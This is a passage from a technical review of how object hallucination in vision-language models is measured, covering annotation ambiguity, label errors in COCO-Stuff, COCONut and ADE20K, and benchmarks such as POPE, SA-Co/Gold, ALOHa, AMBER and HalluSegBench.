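A three-valued label, like the one Neuhaus and Hein used, lets annotators mark doubtful cases as ambiguous instead of forcing a "yes" or "no". Somebody still has to decide how much doubt makes a case ambiguous, and dropping the ambiguous questions shrinks the test. Neuhaus and Hein found 1.3% of the "no" labels ambiguous in the random version of POPE but 7.3% in the adversarial version, which was designed to be the hardest. Researchers could instead keep these questions and report how often models answer "yes" to them, without counting either answer as an error. The ambiguous label must also be used only for doubt. COCO-Stuff's "unlabeled" class can't serve as a record of doubt because it covers both pixels that the annotator couldn't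 identify and pixels of a known material that isn't on the list.

Other tests, such as POPE-R, keep only clear cases from the start. This gives the most trustworthy labels with the least dispute, and it may be the best choice for a small test. But the score then covers only open skies, wide lawns and wheels in full view. It leaves out slivers and half-hidden parts, where a model has less visual evidence and may rely more on what such scenes usually contain. Two teams may also remove different cases, which makes their error rates hard to compare.

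Using several annotators reveals disagreements that a single annotator's labels can't show, but it costs several times as much and requires a rule for combining their answers. Suppose three people independently check an image, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking a small patch of water. All three will overlook it only 0.8% of the time, so labeling water "absent" only when all three agree removes most of these errors. But if each also has a 3% chance of reporting water that isn't there, an image without water won't be labeled "absent" about 8.7% of the time. Real annotators also aren't independent, since a patch that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the others.

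For stuff and parts, the most practical choice is probably a three-valued label with a written definition for each category, plus extra annotators for the "absent" labels, because a hallucination test relies on those most.

### Three readings of one phrase in SA-Co/Gold

The largest example of the approach with several annotators comes from *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025). SAM 3 is a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and produces a mask for every matching object in an image. It is open-vocabulary, meaning the phrases don't have to come from a fixed list. One of its test sets, SA-Co/Gold, has about 15,800 images and 51,800 different phrases.

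Carion and colleagues argue that such a task is bound to be ambiguous. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, people disagree about what is "large" or "cozy", and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. Datasets with a fixed list of classes can reduce these problems by defining each class carefully, but that isn't feasible for tens of thousands of phrases.

Three people therefore annotated the same image and phrase separately, drawing their masks without seeing SAM 3's output. If an annotator thought the image didn't contain what the phrase named, they drew no mask. Annotators could also reject phrases that don't name something they could outline, such as "blue", or say they were still unsure after looking into it, for example about an animal's species. In the published examples, annotators disagree about how many houses there are and whether a vehicle is a Jeep.

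The scoring program compares the model's masks with each of the three annotations and keeps the best match, so a model can get full credit for an unusual but valid reading of a phrase. *SA-Co/Silver benchmark*, the documentation for a companion test set with only one annotation per phrase, warns that the test set's scores may wrongly penalise such readings.

Carion and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure how well people agree on whether a phrase is present in an image. The coefficient is 1 when two sets of yes-or-no answers match perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. It was 0.99 for the best-matching pair of annotators for each phrase and 0.87 for a randomly chosen pair. The random-pair figure is more informative, because at least two of any three yes-or-no answers must be the same. If half the phrases were present and the disagreements went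 equally in both directions, 0.87 would mean that two people gave the same answer about 93.5% of the time.

Best-match scoring works well for testing whether a model can find things, but it is lenient for testing hallucination. If one annotator sees a Jeep and two don't, a model can mark the Jeep or leave it out and match at least one annotator either way. A hallucination test could treat such a split as "unclear".

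The three annotations also don't cover all of SA-Co/Gold. Many of its phrases are hard negatives, which name something that is absent but easily confused with something present, such as "tabby cat" for a photograph of a Siamese. There were so many of these that each has only one label. Carion and colleagues collected second opinions on about a thousand of them in each of seven subsets, such as food and sports equipment, and this time annotators had to choose between present and absent. The results aren't broken down into things, stuff and parts, so they can't show whether people agree less about grass and wheels than about Jeeps.

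### How wrong "absent" labels inflate the hallucination rate

A yes-or-no test measures hallucination by asking about things labelled absent and counting the "yes" answers. Let $m$ be the share of these labels that are wrong, $h$ the model's true hallucination rate (how often it answers "yes" when the thing really is absent), and $r$ how often it answers "yes" about the things that are present despite their label. A share $1-m$ of the questions concern things that really are absent and produce "yes" answers at the rate $h$. The remaining share $m$ produce them at the rate $r$. The test counts both as errors, so

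$$\text{observed false-positive rate} = (1-m)h + mr.$$

If $h = 0.05$, $m = 0.10$ and $r = 0.95$, the observed rate is $0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14$. This is almost three times the true hallucination rate, and about two thirds of the answers counted as hallucinations are correct.

The observed rate exceeds the true one by $m(r-h)$, so wrong labels inflate the rate most for models that are good at detecting what is there. A second model with a higher hallucination rate, $h = 0.07$, that detects only 60% of the things with wrong labels would have an observed rate of $0.063 + 0.060 = 0.123$. It would rank above the first model, although it hallucinates more and detects less.

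Even a small $m$ matters when models rarely hallucinate. In the popular version of POPE, PaliGemma2-10B, an open model from Google, answered "yes" to 39 of the 1,500 questions labelled "no". Neuhaus and Hein found that 2.6% of these labels were wrong, and their corrected counts imply that 5 to 10 of the model's 39 apparent hallucinations, or up to about a quarter, were correct answers about objects in the image.

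If a test treats the lack of a label for sky or grass as proof of absence, $m$ could be much higher than it is for COCO's 80 categories. $m$ also depends on the definition of presence. A street scene with sky visible only through leaves correctly has no sky label under Cityscapes' definition, but it does contain sky under the ordinary meaning of "Is there sky in the image?" Unless the prompt includes the definition, the model gets only the question, so the ordinary meaning is fairer for estimating $m$.

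In principle, researchers can correct the observed rate by rearranging the formula:

$$h = \frac{\text{observed rate} - mr}{1-m}.$$

They could estimate $m$ by rechecking a sample of the "absent" labels. Estimating $r$ from the model's answers about things labelled present is risky, because the people and carrots that COCO's annotators overlooked were hard to see, and a model may overlook them too. PaliGemma2-10B answered "yes" for roughly 90% of the objects whose "yes" labels Neuhaus and Hein confirmed, but for at most 10 of the 39 objects wrongly labelled "no" in the popular version. If $r$ is really 0.5 for such cases, the observed rate in the example is 0.095. A correction that assumes $r = 0.95$ would then give a hallucination rate of zero, when the true rate is 5%.

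Rechecking the images themselves is safer, and people need to recheck only those where the model answers "yes". With the original values, that happens for 140 of 1,000 "absent" labels. Rechecking those 140 would show that the thing is present in 95 of them and that the other 45 are real hallucinations. Dividing 45 by 1,000 gives 4.5%, close to the true rate of 5%. The small gap remains because the 1,000 still includes 100 cases where the thing is present.

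## Turning COCO-Stuff masks into labels of presence and absence

Rechecking a model's "yes" answers by hand is practical only if most of the labels already exist. For stuff, COCO-Stuff is the natural source because it covers the same photographs as CHAIR and POPE, but its masks must be converted into the presence labels that a hallucination test needs. A mask of sand is easy to turn into the label "sand: present", but it is much harder to decide when a missing mask means that something is absent.

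### How annotators labelled the stuff

Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari labelled all 164,000 images in COCO's 2017 release. Their dataset's home page provides the labels for the 123,000 training and validation images. The rest are test images.

COCO-Stuff's fixed list of 91 mutually exclusive classes prevents annotators from using different names for the same region and keeps the level of detail consistent. In PASCAL Context, an earlier dataset, annotators chose their own words and used both "bridge" and "footbridge", so a region labeled "bridge" may or may not be a footbridge. For COCO-Stuff, an expert chose classes that cover most of the stuff in the images, occur often enough to be useful, and match the level of detail people normally use.

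The classes form the leaves of a tree. "Indoor", for example, branches into groups such as textiles, which branch into leaves such as "cloth" and "curtain". Annotators could use only the leaves. Each group has leaves for its most frequent kinds and an "other" leaf for the rest. For walls, floors and ceilings, many leaf names also include the material, as in "wall-brick".

A program divided each image into about 1,000 superpixels, which are small patches of similar size whose edges follow the edges in the picture. An annotator then picked a class and painted the patches with a brush. COCO's outlines of things were locked, so an annotator could paint "snow" across a skier without changing the skier's pixels. Each image took about three minutes to annotate. In-house annotators labelled the first 10,000 images, and crowd workers did the rest through a startup called Mighty AI. Every pixel has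 exactly one label, and for about 6% of pixels that label is "unlabeled".

To check how much accuracy is lost by using superpixels, one annotator labelled ten images both with them and by careful freehand painting. Labelling with superpixels was 2.8 times as fast, and the two versions agreed on 96.1% of pixels. Two freehand versions by the same person agreed on 96.6%, so the loss is small when measured by area, but it could matter more for presence. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, an average superpixel covers about 307 pixels, equal to a square 17 or 18 pixels wide. A smaller puddle may share a superpixel with the pavement, and each superpixel can have only one label.

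### What the agreement figure measures

Caesar and colleagues also had three annotators label the same 30 images. On average, two annotators gave the same label to 73.6% of pixels, compared with 66.8% for ADE20K. Their rate of agreement on whether a class was present in an image could be higher or lower than this pixel-level rate.

If two annotators labelling the same beach photo draw the waterline in different places, they might agree on only 90% of pixels but list the same classes. If one labels a small patch of dune plants "grass" and the other labels it "bush", they might agree on 98% of pixels but disagree about whether either class is present. If one labels a large sky "clouds" and the other labels it "sky-other", they disagree about a third of the image and about the presence of two leaf classes, although both recorded a sky.

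Annotators probably disagree mostly about which class to choose. When a single annotator labelled ten images twice with superpixels, 98.7% of pixels matched, so outlines alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points between people. Disagreement about class is a bigger problem for presence labels than disagreement about outlines, which usually leaves those labels unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues studied such differences in ADE20K, where a single expert did the labelling. The expert relabelled 61 images after six months and gave 82.4% of pixels the same label. Name changes affected 6.0% of pixels on average but only 0.3% in the median image, because a few images had large regions renamed. In one of them, the expert labelled a region "snow" the first time and "ground" the second. A test that used the second set of labels would count a model's correct mention of snow as a hallucination.

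### From pixels to presence labels

A cautious conversion has five steps.

1. **Measure each class.** The home page recommends files that store all the labels for an image in one map, in which each pixel holds a class number and 255 means "unlabeled". A program counts the pixels of each class and divides by the size of the image. The separate stuff-only files need care, because they contain a class called "other" that covers all the things.
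2. **Add up the groups.** The area of water is the total area of sea, river and the other leaves in that group.
3. **Map caption nouns to the tree.** Someone has to write a dictionary that links each noun to a leaf, a group or a combination of leaves.
4. **List what could hide each class.** Grass might be under "bush", for instance, or in an unlabelled region.
5. **Assign a label.** A class is absent only if no part of the image could plausibly contain it.

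For a class or group $c$, let $a_c$ be the share of the image with that label, $u$ the unlabelled share, and $q_c$ the share with other labels that could hide $c$. With a minimum area $\tau$, the rule is

$$
\text{label}(c) =
\begin{cases}
\text{present} & \text{if } a_c \ge \tau,\\
\text{absent} & \text{if } a_c = 0 \text{ and } u + q_c < \tau,\\
\text{unclear} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

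A threshold of 1%, or about ten superpixels, seems a reasonable start for most stuff.

Building the dictionary takes judgement. None of the common caption nouns "street", "field", "water", "building" and "beach" is the name of a leaf. "Street" can map to "road", and "water" and "building" are groups. "Field" might mean grass, dirt or a playing field. "Beach" has no entry, but one could count it as present when an image contains both sand and water. "Wood" has its own leaf but also appears in "floor-wood" and "wall-wood", which belong to other groups.

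The class names should come from the released list, not from the paper. For example, the class the paper calls "vegetation-other" is "plant-other" in *Source code for mmseg.datasets.coco_stuff*, from the image segmentation library MMSegmentation.

### One beach photograph, three hallucination rates

In an invented example, a photograph's pixels are labelled 35% sky-other, 30% sand, 20% sea and 5% person, with 10% unlabelled. A model describes it as "A person walks along the beach beside the water, with clouds above and grass behind." The official COCO-Stuff list has separate leaf classes for clouds, sky-other, sand, sea and grass.

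The table shows the four stuff nouns scored in three ways. The first uses only exact class names, the second adds groups and combinations, and the third also allows "unclear".

| Noun | Exact names | With groups and combinations | With "unclear" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | Not scored | Present (sand and sea) | Present |
| Water | Not scored | Present (sea) | Present |
| Clouds | Absent | Absent | Unclear |
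| Grass | Absent | Absent | Unclear |
| Hallucinated / scored | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0/2 |

The same caption and the same masks give a hallucination rate of 100%, 50% or 0%.

If an image has no "clouds" mask, it is unclear whether clouds are absent, because an annotator who saw thin clouds in a blue sky could reasonably have painted the whole sky as "sky-other". Annotators faced this choice often. Dataset Ninja, a website that catalogues image datasets, counts 2,230 images with sky-other and 1,524 with clouds in an early release of 10,000 images.

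Grass is unclear only because of the unlabelled region. An annotator who recognised grass there would have labelled it, so grass is less likely to be there than the size of the region suggests. But a shaded patch of dune grass could have been too hard to identify. If the unlabelled share were 0.4%, grass would count as absent, and the caption would have one hallucination among three scored nouns.

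With 10% of the image unlabelled, no stuff class can be labelled absent under the rule, not even carpet. Dataset Ninja reports unlabelled pixels in 8,759 of the 10,000 early images, where they cover 13.7% of the image on average. That is more than in the full dataset, but it still suggests a strict rule would produce no "absent" labels for a large share of images.

One remedy is to use only the fully labelled images. The early release has 1,241 of them, more than twice as many as standard POPE uses, and if the same proportion holds for all the public images, there are about 15,000. Fully labelled images may show simpler scenes than average, in which case a model would probably make fewer mistakes on them. The other remedy is for a person to look at the unlabelled region and rule out what it obviously isn't, such as carpet when the region is part of a beach.

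A test needs only a few of the possible questions about absent classes in each image. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average COCO-Stuff image contains 4.92% of the 171 thing and stuff classes, or about eight, which leaves more than 160 candidates for "absent".

### Where the conversion fails

Each pixel has only one label, so the masks omit any other label that is also true of it. The person on the beach is presumably wearing clothes, and "clothes" is a leaf in COCO-Stuff, but the locked pixels are labeled only "person". A program that ignored this would treat every mention of that person's clothes as a hallucination. Metal and plastic raise the same problem because so many things are made of them. For these classes, $q_c$ has to include the things that might be wearing clothes or made of the material.

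The masks can also miss thin or see-through stuff. If a wire fence stands in front of a lawn, each pixel can have the label "fence" or "grass" but not both, and a net or a light fog raises the same difficulty. The locked outlines of things can hide stuff too. In *COCONut*, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) re-examined COCO's masks and found loose outlines around things, including a mask for a crowd that spread over the playing field. COCO-Stuff's annotators could not label the part of the field that this mask covered.

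The "other" classes hide errors in the opposite direction. If a model describes a lake as a swimming pool, a dictionary that maps both words to "water-other" will count the pool as present. The label shows that water is present, but not what kind. For "pool" or "puddle", the safest label is "unclear" unless someone looks at the picture.

Some labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues found two images in which objects had stuff labels, after noticing that most of the segmentation models they tested scored zero on them. Screening for images where many models fail takes little effort, but it will miss errors that the models share with the annotators.

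### An earlier set of presence tasks

Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, turned COCO-Stuff into presence labels to study a related problem in image classifiers. They wanted to know how well a classifier recognises a cow on pavement or avoids reporting a car on an empty street.

They defined 171 yes-or-no tasks, one for each thing and stuff class. They count 81 things and 90 kinds of stuff, although the dataset has 80 and 91. They labelled a class present if it had a mask and absent otherwise. They describe no minimum area or "unclear" label, and they ignored unlabelled pixels.

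To find unusual images automatically, they looked for context cues, meaning classes that tend to appear with the target and take up more space. For a target $Y$ and a possible cue $C$, they calculated

$$A(C, Y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Area}(C) - \text{Area}(Y) \mid Y \text{ is present}],$$

where a class that isn't in the image has an area of zero. If the average difference was more than 5% of the image, $C$ counted as a cue. This made road a cue for cars and grass a cue for cows. A "hard positive" contains the target while every cue covers less than 10% of the image. A "hard negative" lacks the target although at least one cue covers more than 10%.

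Classifiers did worse on the hard images in nearly all 171 tasks. Madras and Zemel then kept 12 tasks where the gap was especially large. For fire hydrants, a classifier with standard training missed 46% of the hard positives. Across the 12 tasks, standard training averaged an AUC of 0.865 on hard images. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image with the target than to a random image without it.) The best method, which also used labels for the main cue during training, reached 0.911.

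When they instead defined unusual images by how much the images' captions differed from typical captions for the target, the two figures were 0.826 and 0.849. Their main conclusion was that the benefit of the better training method depended heavily on the definition of "unusual".

All 12 tasks target things, such as cars, bowls and kites, and use stuff only as context. The simple presence rule does little harm to these context cues, because a missed puddle won't push a cue past 10% of the image. The rule is less safe for the targets, because Deng and colleagues found that COCO's thing labels are incomplete. Many masks for bananas, carrots and apples are missing, so some hard negatives may contain the target. The rule would also be risky in a test of whether a model reports a puddle that isn't there.

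Their formula would also have to change for stuff. An image with a cow is likely to contain grass, but across all images with grass, cows cover far less area than grass does, so $A(\text{cow}, \text{grass})$ is negative and cows never count as a cue for grass. A stuff version of POPE's adversarial questions could instead use the probability of grass given a cow, which can be estimated from COCO-Stuff. Caesar and colleagues found that snowboards always appear surrounded by snow, so a snowboard would be a strong cue for snow.

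### Fewer classes in COCO's panoptic labels

COCO's panoptic labels combine the masks for things and stuff, and reduce the 91 stuff classes to 53. The class list in *coco panoptic*, from the object detection library MMDetection, includes 17 classes whose names end in "-merged", such as "grass-merged" and "sky-other-merged". It has no separate class for clouds, but sand, sea, river and "water-other" remain separate.

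The smaller list removes some arbitrary choices. A cloudy sky gets the panoptic label "sky", whichever label the annotator chose. But the labels can no longer confirm a mention of clouds, so "clouds" stays unclear in the beach example. Fog, clothes and metal have no class either. Since the masks come from COCO-Stuff, merging also cannot recover regions that the original annotators missed or correct those they misidentified.

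### Corrections in COCONut

COCONut keeps the 133 panoptic classes but has new masks for 383,000 images, including COCO's 5,000 validation images. For stuff, a segmentation model proposed masks and people corrected them by clicking on points that did or didn't belong in the mask. The human checks were necessary because 78% of the machine's proposals for things and stuff failed inspection in the first round, and 43% still failed in the last round, after retraining on corrected masks. Two experts then checked a random half of the finished masks.

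Deng and colleagues found several kinds of error in the old masks. Missing masks and wrong classes affect presence labels, as when COCO's annotators labelled trees as dirt, but rough boundaries rarely do.

The comparison between old and new validation labels gives the nearest thing to an agreement rate for the presence of stuff. It uses recognition quality, which *PanDA* (2019) defines as

$$\text{RQ} = \frac{TP}{TP + \frac{1}{2}FP + \frac{1}{2}FN}.$$

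Here $TP$ is the number of matching masks, $FP$ the number of unmatched masks in the old labels, and $FN$ the number of unmatched masks in the new ones. Two masks match if they have the same class and their shared area is more than half of their combined area. For stuff, RQ averaged over classes was 80.8%. If the old and new labels have the same number of unmatched masks, about a fifth of the masks in each set have no match.

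Agreement on presence must be at least this high. Stuff has only one mask per class in each image, and *Learning to Fuse Things and Stuff* (2018) points out that this makes the scoring harsher on stuff than on things. If both versions contain grass but outline it very differently, RQ counts one false positive and one false negative, although they agree that grass is present. If this happens in $k$ images, the equivalent score for presence is

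$$\frac{TP + k}{TP + \frac{1}{2}FP + \frac{1}{2}FN}.$$

With 80 matches and 20 unmatched masks on each side, RQ is 80%. If the class is present in both versions in $k = 10$ of the unmatched cases, agreement on presence is 90%. Deng and colleagues don't report $k$, so 80.8% is a lower bound on agreement on presence.

Even when many masks are missing, only a small share of the "absent" labels may be wrong. Suppose the old labels for an image list five of the 53 stuff classes and miss one that is there. Then only one of the 48 "absent" labels is wrong, about 2%. But if a test includes only questions about the three most plausible absent classes, and the missed class is one of them, the share is a third. As the label-error formula implies, the test would greatly exaggerate the hallucination rate. Adversarial questions about stuff therefore need human checks, even if random ones don't.

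Some differences between the versions come from new definitions. The supplement to *COCONut* (2024) defines "bed" to include its pillows and blankets, and the "pillow" and "blanket" classes cover only those found elsewhere. "Tree" includes bushes. It also reports that COCO often labelled playing fields as dirt, and gives a rule for telling the two apart.

Such rules make masks more consistent but don't always make presence labels better. A caption may correctly mention a pillow on a bed when COCONut has no pillow mask for that image. Under the original labels, the same caption might have been scored correctly. Anyone who converts COCONut should add "bed" to the list of labels whose masks could include a pillow.

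The conversion can still use the group structure. *download coconut*, a script for obtaining the dataset, lists each class's group, such as water for "river" and ground for "sand".

### ADE20K's open list of names

ADE20K has fewer images but a much larger vocabulary. Its annotator could add new names as needed and ended up with 3,169, including names of parts. The standard benchmark uses the 150 object and stuff classes that cover the most area. The 35 stuff classes among them account for about 61% of all pixels.

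An open list of labels avoids some vague "other" classes, but it makes absence harder to infer because the annotator may have used a different word. The dataset also has fewer images per class. Caesar and colleagues count only 20 stuff classes that occur in at least 1,000 of its images, compared with 84 in COCO-Stuff.

Relying on one expert makes a missing label better evidence of absence, although the expert also overlooked some objects. When two outside annotators labelled 20 of the images, their labels differed from the expert's on 58.5% and 75% of pixels. For the better of the two, most of the difference came from objects that the outsider had not labelled. The expert marked an average of 29 regions per image, and the outsiders marked 16.

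ADE20K's annotator outlined objects in full, including parts hidden behind other objects, and a program then worked out which object was in front. A test of what is visible should use the finished masks, because an original outline may include the part of a wall hidden behind a sofa.

It isn't clear that people label stuff less consistently than things. Kirillov and colleagues compared two annotations of the same images in three datasets, including 64 images from ADE20K, and found that consistency was fairly similar for stuff and things. But their score also depends on how well the masks overlap, so it has the same limits as the COCONut comparison.

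| Labels | Stuff classes | Images with labels | Name for a cloudy sky | Main risk when inferring absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff | 91 | 123,000 (public) | Clouds or sky-other | Another label may hide the class |
| COCO panoptic | 53 | 123,000 | Sky-other-merged | Errors carried over from COCO-Stuff |
| COCONut | 53 | 383,000 | Sky-other-merged | Some stuff belongs to a thing, such as a pillow to a bed |
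| ADE20K benchmark | 35 | 22,000 | Sky | The annotator may have used another name |

COCONut's relabelled validation images are probably the best starting point for broad words such as "sky", "grass" and "water", because people have corrected the masks and researchers already use the photographs. COCO-Stuff remains useful for finer words such as "clouds" and "fog", as long as someone checks the image before counting a mention as a hallucination.

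## Scorers that go beyond a fixed object list

Some scorers get their labels from a segmentation program, human captions or annotators with a longer list, rather than from converted masks. These scorers accept more words than CHAIR does, but they still need evidence about whether each named thing is in the image. In *THRONE*, for example, a language model reads 5,000 free-form descriptions and answers 400,000 questions about which objects they mention. The model can handle any wording, but the main experiments cover only COCO's 80 categories because their labels are exhaustive.

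### POPE with labels from SEEM

Li and colleagues also built a version of POPE for images without human labels. They ran SEEM, a model that automatically segments an image and names its regions, and wrote the usual yes-or-no questions from its output.

On COCO images, F1 on the adversarial questions fell from 71.37 to 62.70 for MiniGPT-4 and from 78.45 to 71.96 for InstructBLIP. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to SEEM's finer-grained output. Both models date from 2023, so the scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the labels.

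The two models changed in opposite ways, which the F1 scores don't show. Half of POPE's questions are about absent things, so the rate of "yes" answers to those questions is twice the overall "yes" rate, minus recall. The table gives this rate for the adversarial questions.

| Model | Source of labels | "Yes" to things labelled present | "Yes" to things labelled absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | COCO | 83.3% | 50.1% |
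| MiniGPT-4 | SEEM | 64.0% | 40.1% |
| InstructBLIP | COCO | 93.3% | 44.6% |
| InstructBLIP | SEEM | 96.1% | 71.1% |

MiniGPT-4's apparent hallucination rate fell by ten points, but its F1 also dropped because it answered "no" to many more of the things SEEM had found. Its F1 was lower than the 66.38 LLaVA got by answering "yes" to over 99% of the questions. InstructBLIP's apparent hallucination rate rose by 26 points.

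Finer categories could explain InstructBLIP's result, since an absent category might closely resemble a present one. Labels that wrongly mark a category as absent could also explain it, but not fully, because they should have raised MiniGPT-4's rate too. Unfamiliar category names might have made MiniGPT-4 answer "no" more often, though the published results don't test this.

Results from a smaller model, BLIP, give a rough upper limit on how many "absent" labels are wrong. On the adversarial questions for another dataset, A-OKVQA, BLIP answered "yes" for 89.5% of the things SEEM labelled present and 24.8% of those it labelled absent. If BLIP recognises the things SEEM missed as often as the things SEEM found, at most 24.8/89.5, or about 28%, of the "absent" labels are wrong. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for 66.1% of the things labelled absent. Even if 28% of those labels are wrong, InstructBLIP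 hallucinated on more than half of the rest. The limit is loose. It is many times the 2.2% that Neuhaus and Hein found for COCO's adversarial labels, and it would be higher still if the things SEEM missed were also harder for BLIP to recognise.

It is also unclear whether any of these questions were about stuff. "Finer" could mean that SEEM's categories included pavement and walls, or only that they had narrower names for objects. Li and colleagues neither list the categories nor report results for each one. They do warn that SEEM's labels may not match human annotations. The scores shouldn't be cited as evidence about stuff until someone has counted the stuff names in the question files.

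### ALOHa and OpenCHAIR

*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to handle phrases that CHAIR's word list can't, such as "grassy field" or "wooden counter". ChatGPT lists the visible objects, including their adjectives, in a model's caption and in human captions of the same image. Objects found by a detector trained on COCO are added to the list from the human captions to form the reference list. A second program measures how similar the phrases are in meaning and pairs each object in the model's caption with a reference object so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Each object's score is its similarity to its partner, from 0 to 1, and the lowest object score is the caption's score.

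Two datasets were created to test the method. HAT contains 490 machine-written captions of COCO images, in which trained experts marked every wrong word. The other contains 2,500 pairs of captions for images from nocaps, which has many objects outside COCO's list. In each pair, one caption has an object swapped for a related one.

The abstract reports that ALOHa correctly identifies 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on HAT and 30.8% more on nocaps. These are differences in percentage points. Among captions known to contain a hallucination, ALOHa picked out a hallucinated object in 20.3% of cases on HAT and CHAIR did so in 6.7%. On nocaps, the figures were 45.2% and 14.4%. (ALOHa's 45.2% is lower than its results for each of the three groups of images that make up the total, which range from 47.3% to 48.8%, so one of these numbers is probably a mistake. The gain is large either way.)

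ALOHa was about three times as good as CHAIR on both sets but still missed four out of five cases on HAT, partly because HAT includes wrong verbs and relations, which no object scorer can find. CHAIR was still better on the COCO objects it was designed for. On FOIL, an older dataset in which one COCO object replaces another, it succeeded in 79% of cases and ALOHa in 40%.

ALOHa can score stuff. In one example it extracts "field" as an object and leaves out "background" and "picture". Its instructions for ChatGPT exclude only things with no visual presence, such as light, sound and emotions, so sky and walls should count. But ALOHa has little evidence for them, because a detector trained on COCO's objects won't find them and the human captions may not mention them. In another example, a model correctly described a "cloudy sky", but the phrase scored only 0.45 because no reference caption supported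 it. Elsewhere, Petryk and colleagues highlight objects that score 0.5 or less as likely hallucinations.

ALOHa's instructions have no rule about parts. A wheel would presumably count as an object, but people who describe a car in one sentence seldom mention its wheels, so a correct mention could easily get a low score. ALOHa also merges repeated objects and ignores how many there are, so it can't detect the error when a caption says a three-legged dog has four legs.

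Because ALOHa keeps adjectives, it could in principle catch errors about material that COCO-Stuff's masks can't check, such as a steel table described as wooden. But its similarity scores seem too coarse for this. "Tall building" scored 0.59 both in a caption that the experts marked as correct and in one where "tall" was the error.

OpenCHAIR, the benchmark by Ben-Kish and colleagues, also relies on a language model. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, a program extracts the objects from a caption, and the language model judges each one to be real, hallucinated or uncertain. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) presents this step as a replacement for CHAIR's fixed lists of synonyms. The score is

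$$C_O = \frac{|\{\text{hallucinated objects}\}|}{|\{\text{hallucinated objects}\}| + |\{\text{real objects}\}|}.$$

The score excludes uncertain objects. If a caption names ten objects and the language model labels five real, two hallucinated and three uncertain, the score is 2/7, or 29%. If the other seven labels are right, the true rate could be from 20% to 50%.

Since the reference captions leave things out, the language model may label a correct mention of a kitchen wall or drawer handles as hallucinated or uncertain. The published procedure has no separate rule for sky, walls or parts, so their treatment depends on what the program extracts as an object and what the reference caption mentions.

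### AMBER's list of visible objects

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) deliberately included stuff in *AMBER*. They collected 1,004 images and had several groups of annotators list all visible objects in each, including background such as carpet and floor. They then combined the lists, checked them by hand and discarded images too hard to annotate fully.

To score a description, a program extracts its nouns and keeps those that appear anywhere in AMBER's annotations. This removes words such as "picture", "distance" and "side". If $R'$ is the set of nouns that remain and $A$ the list of objects for that image, the hallucination score is

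$$1 - \frac{|R' \cap A|}{|R'|}.$$

AMBER's vocabulary is therefore broader than COCO's but still closed. An invented carpet counts as an error because "carpet" is on the list, but an invented object that isn't on the list for any of the 1,004 images doesn't affect the score.

This design could cause problems for parts, because "all visible objects" leaves unclear whether a wheel counts as an object. If no annotator listed a wheel, the program discards every mention of wheels, including hallucinated ones. If an annotator listed one in even a single image, "wheel" enters the vocabulary, and a correct mention of a wheel in any other image counts as a hallucination unless someone listed it there too.

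The annotators also listed things that are definitely absent from each image but that a model is likely to imagine. AMBER uses this list for its yes-or-no questions about existence and for a separate score, the share of a description's nouns that are on the list.

The original results cover nine models from 2023 and are now dated, but they show how the choice of measure can change a ranking. GPT-4V had the lowest share of hallucinated objects, 4.6%, and mentioned 67% of the annotated objects. Yet 30.7% of its descriptions contained at least one hallucination, compared with 23.6% for Qwen-VL, which mentioned only 49% of the annotated objects. All these figures combine stuff, such as floors and carpets, with things, such as dogs and cars, so they can't show whether a model did worse on stuff or on things.

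### Tests that require a mask

Some VLMs can mark the pixels that match a description, which lets testers check for hallucination. If a model produces a mask for a bus in a picture with no bus, it has hallucinated the bus, and the mask shows which region it labeled as one.

*Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (Li, Juvekar and colleagues, 2025) presents HalluSegBench, a set of 3,673 image pairs covering 816 object classes. In each pair, an image editor has replaced one object with a similar one, such as a blue bus with a yellow taxi, and left the rest of the scene unchanged. People then filtered out poor edits. The tester asks the model to mark both objects in both images. The model should mark the bus in the original and the taxi in the edited version, and return nothing for the other two requests.

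When a model marks something that isn't there, the benchmark measures how bad the mistake is. Let $M$ be the mask of the object that is really there, $C$ the area of the false mask that falls on that object, and $N$ the area that falls elsewhere. The Confusion Mask Score is

$$\text{CMS} = \frac{\alpha |C| + |N|}{\alpha |M|}, \qquad \alpha > 1,$$

so confusing the taxi with a bus costs more than marking a random patch of road. A score of 0 means that the model correctly returned nothing.

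LISA-7B, an early model of this type, scored 0.31 when asked for the replacement object in the original image and 0.73 when asked for the original object in the edited image. Across nine models and two types of request, the score was worse for the edited image in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Li, Juvekar and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on context than on what is visible. This is plausible, but an edited taxi that kept some of the bus's shape could produce the same pattern. Their own model, trained on separate pairs from the benchmark, scored 0.11 and 0.40 on the first type of request.

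The main results don't give separate scores for stuff or parts, and the most common replacements are between things, such as an elephant and a giraffe. The same design could work for stuff. For example, an editor could replace a lawn with gravel, and the tester could ask for grass. But the score would need a cap, because a few large false masks could dominate the average. Suppose $\alpha = 3$ and the real object covers 10% of the image. A false mask that exactly covers the object scores 1. If a model marks the whole image as grass, the score is $(3 \times 10 + 90)/(3 \times 10) = 4$.

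*GroundingSuite* sorts the descriptions in its test set into stuff, parts, single objects and multiple objects. The stuff examples include an overcast sky, snow in a forest and hay on the ground, and the parts include a bird's beak and a woman's left arm. A VLM wrote the descriptions, and another step filtered out those that didn't match the marked region. Since the descriptions are meant to be true, a low score for stuff means that a model failed to find stuff that was in the picture, such as the hay. The score doesn't measure how often the model would mark hay in a picture without any.

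The sorting was automatic too. The instructions define parts by example, listing facial features and body parts, but don't mention wheels or handles, which could be sorted as single objects instead. A good score on "parts" may therefore apply mostly to people and animals.

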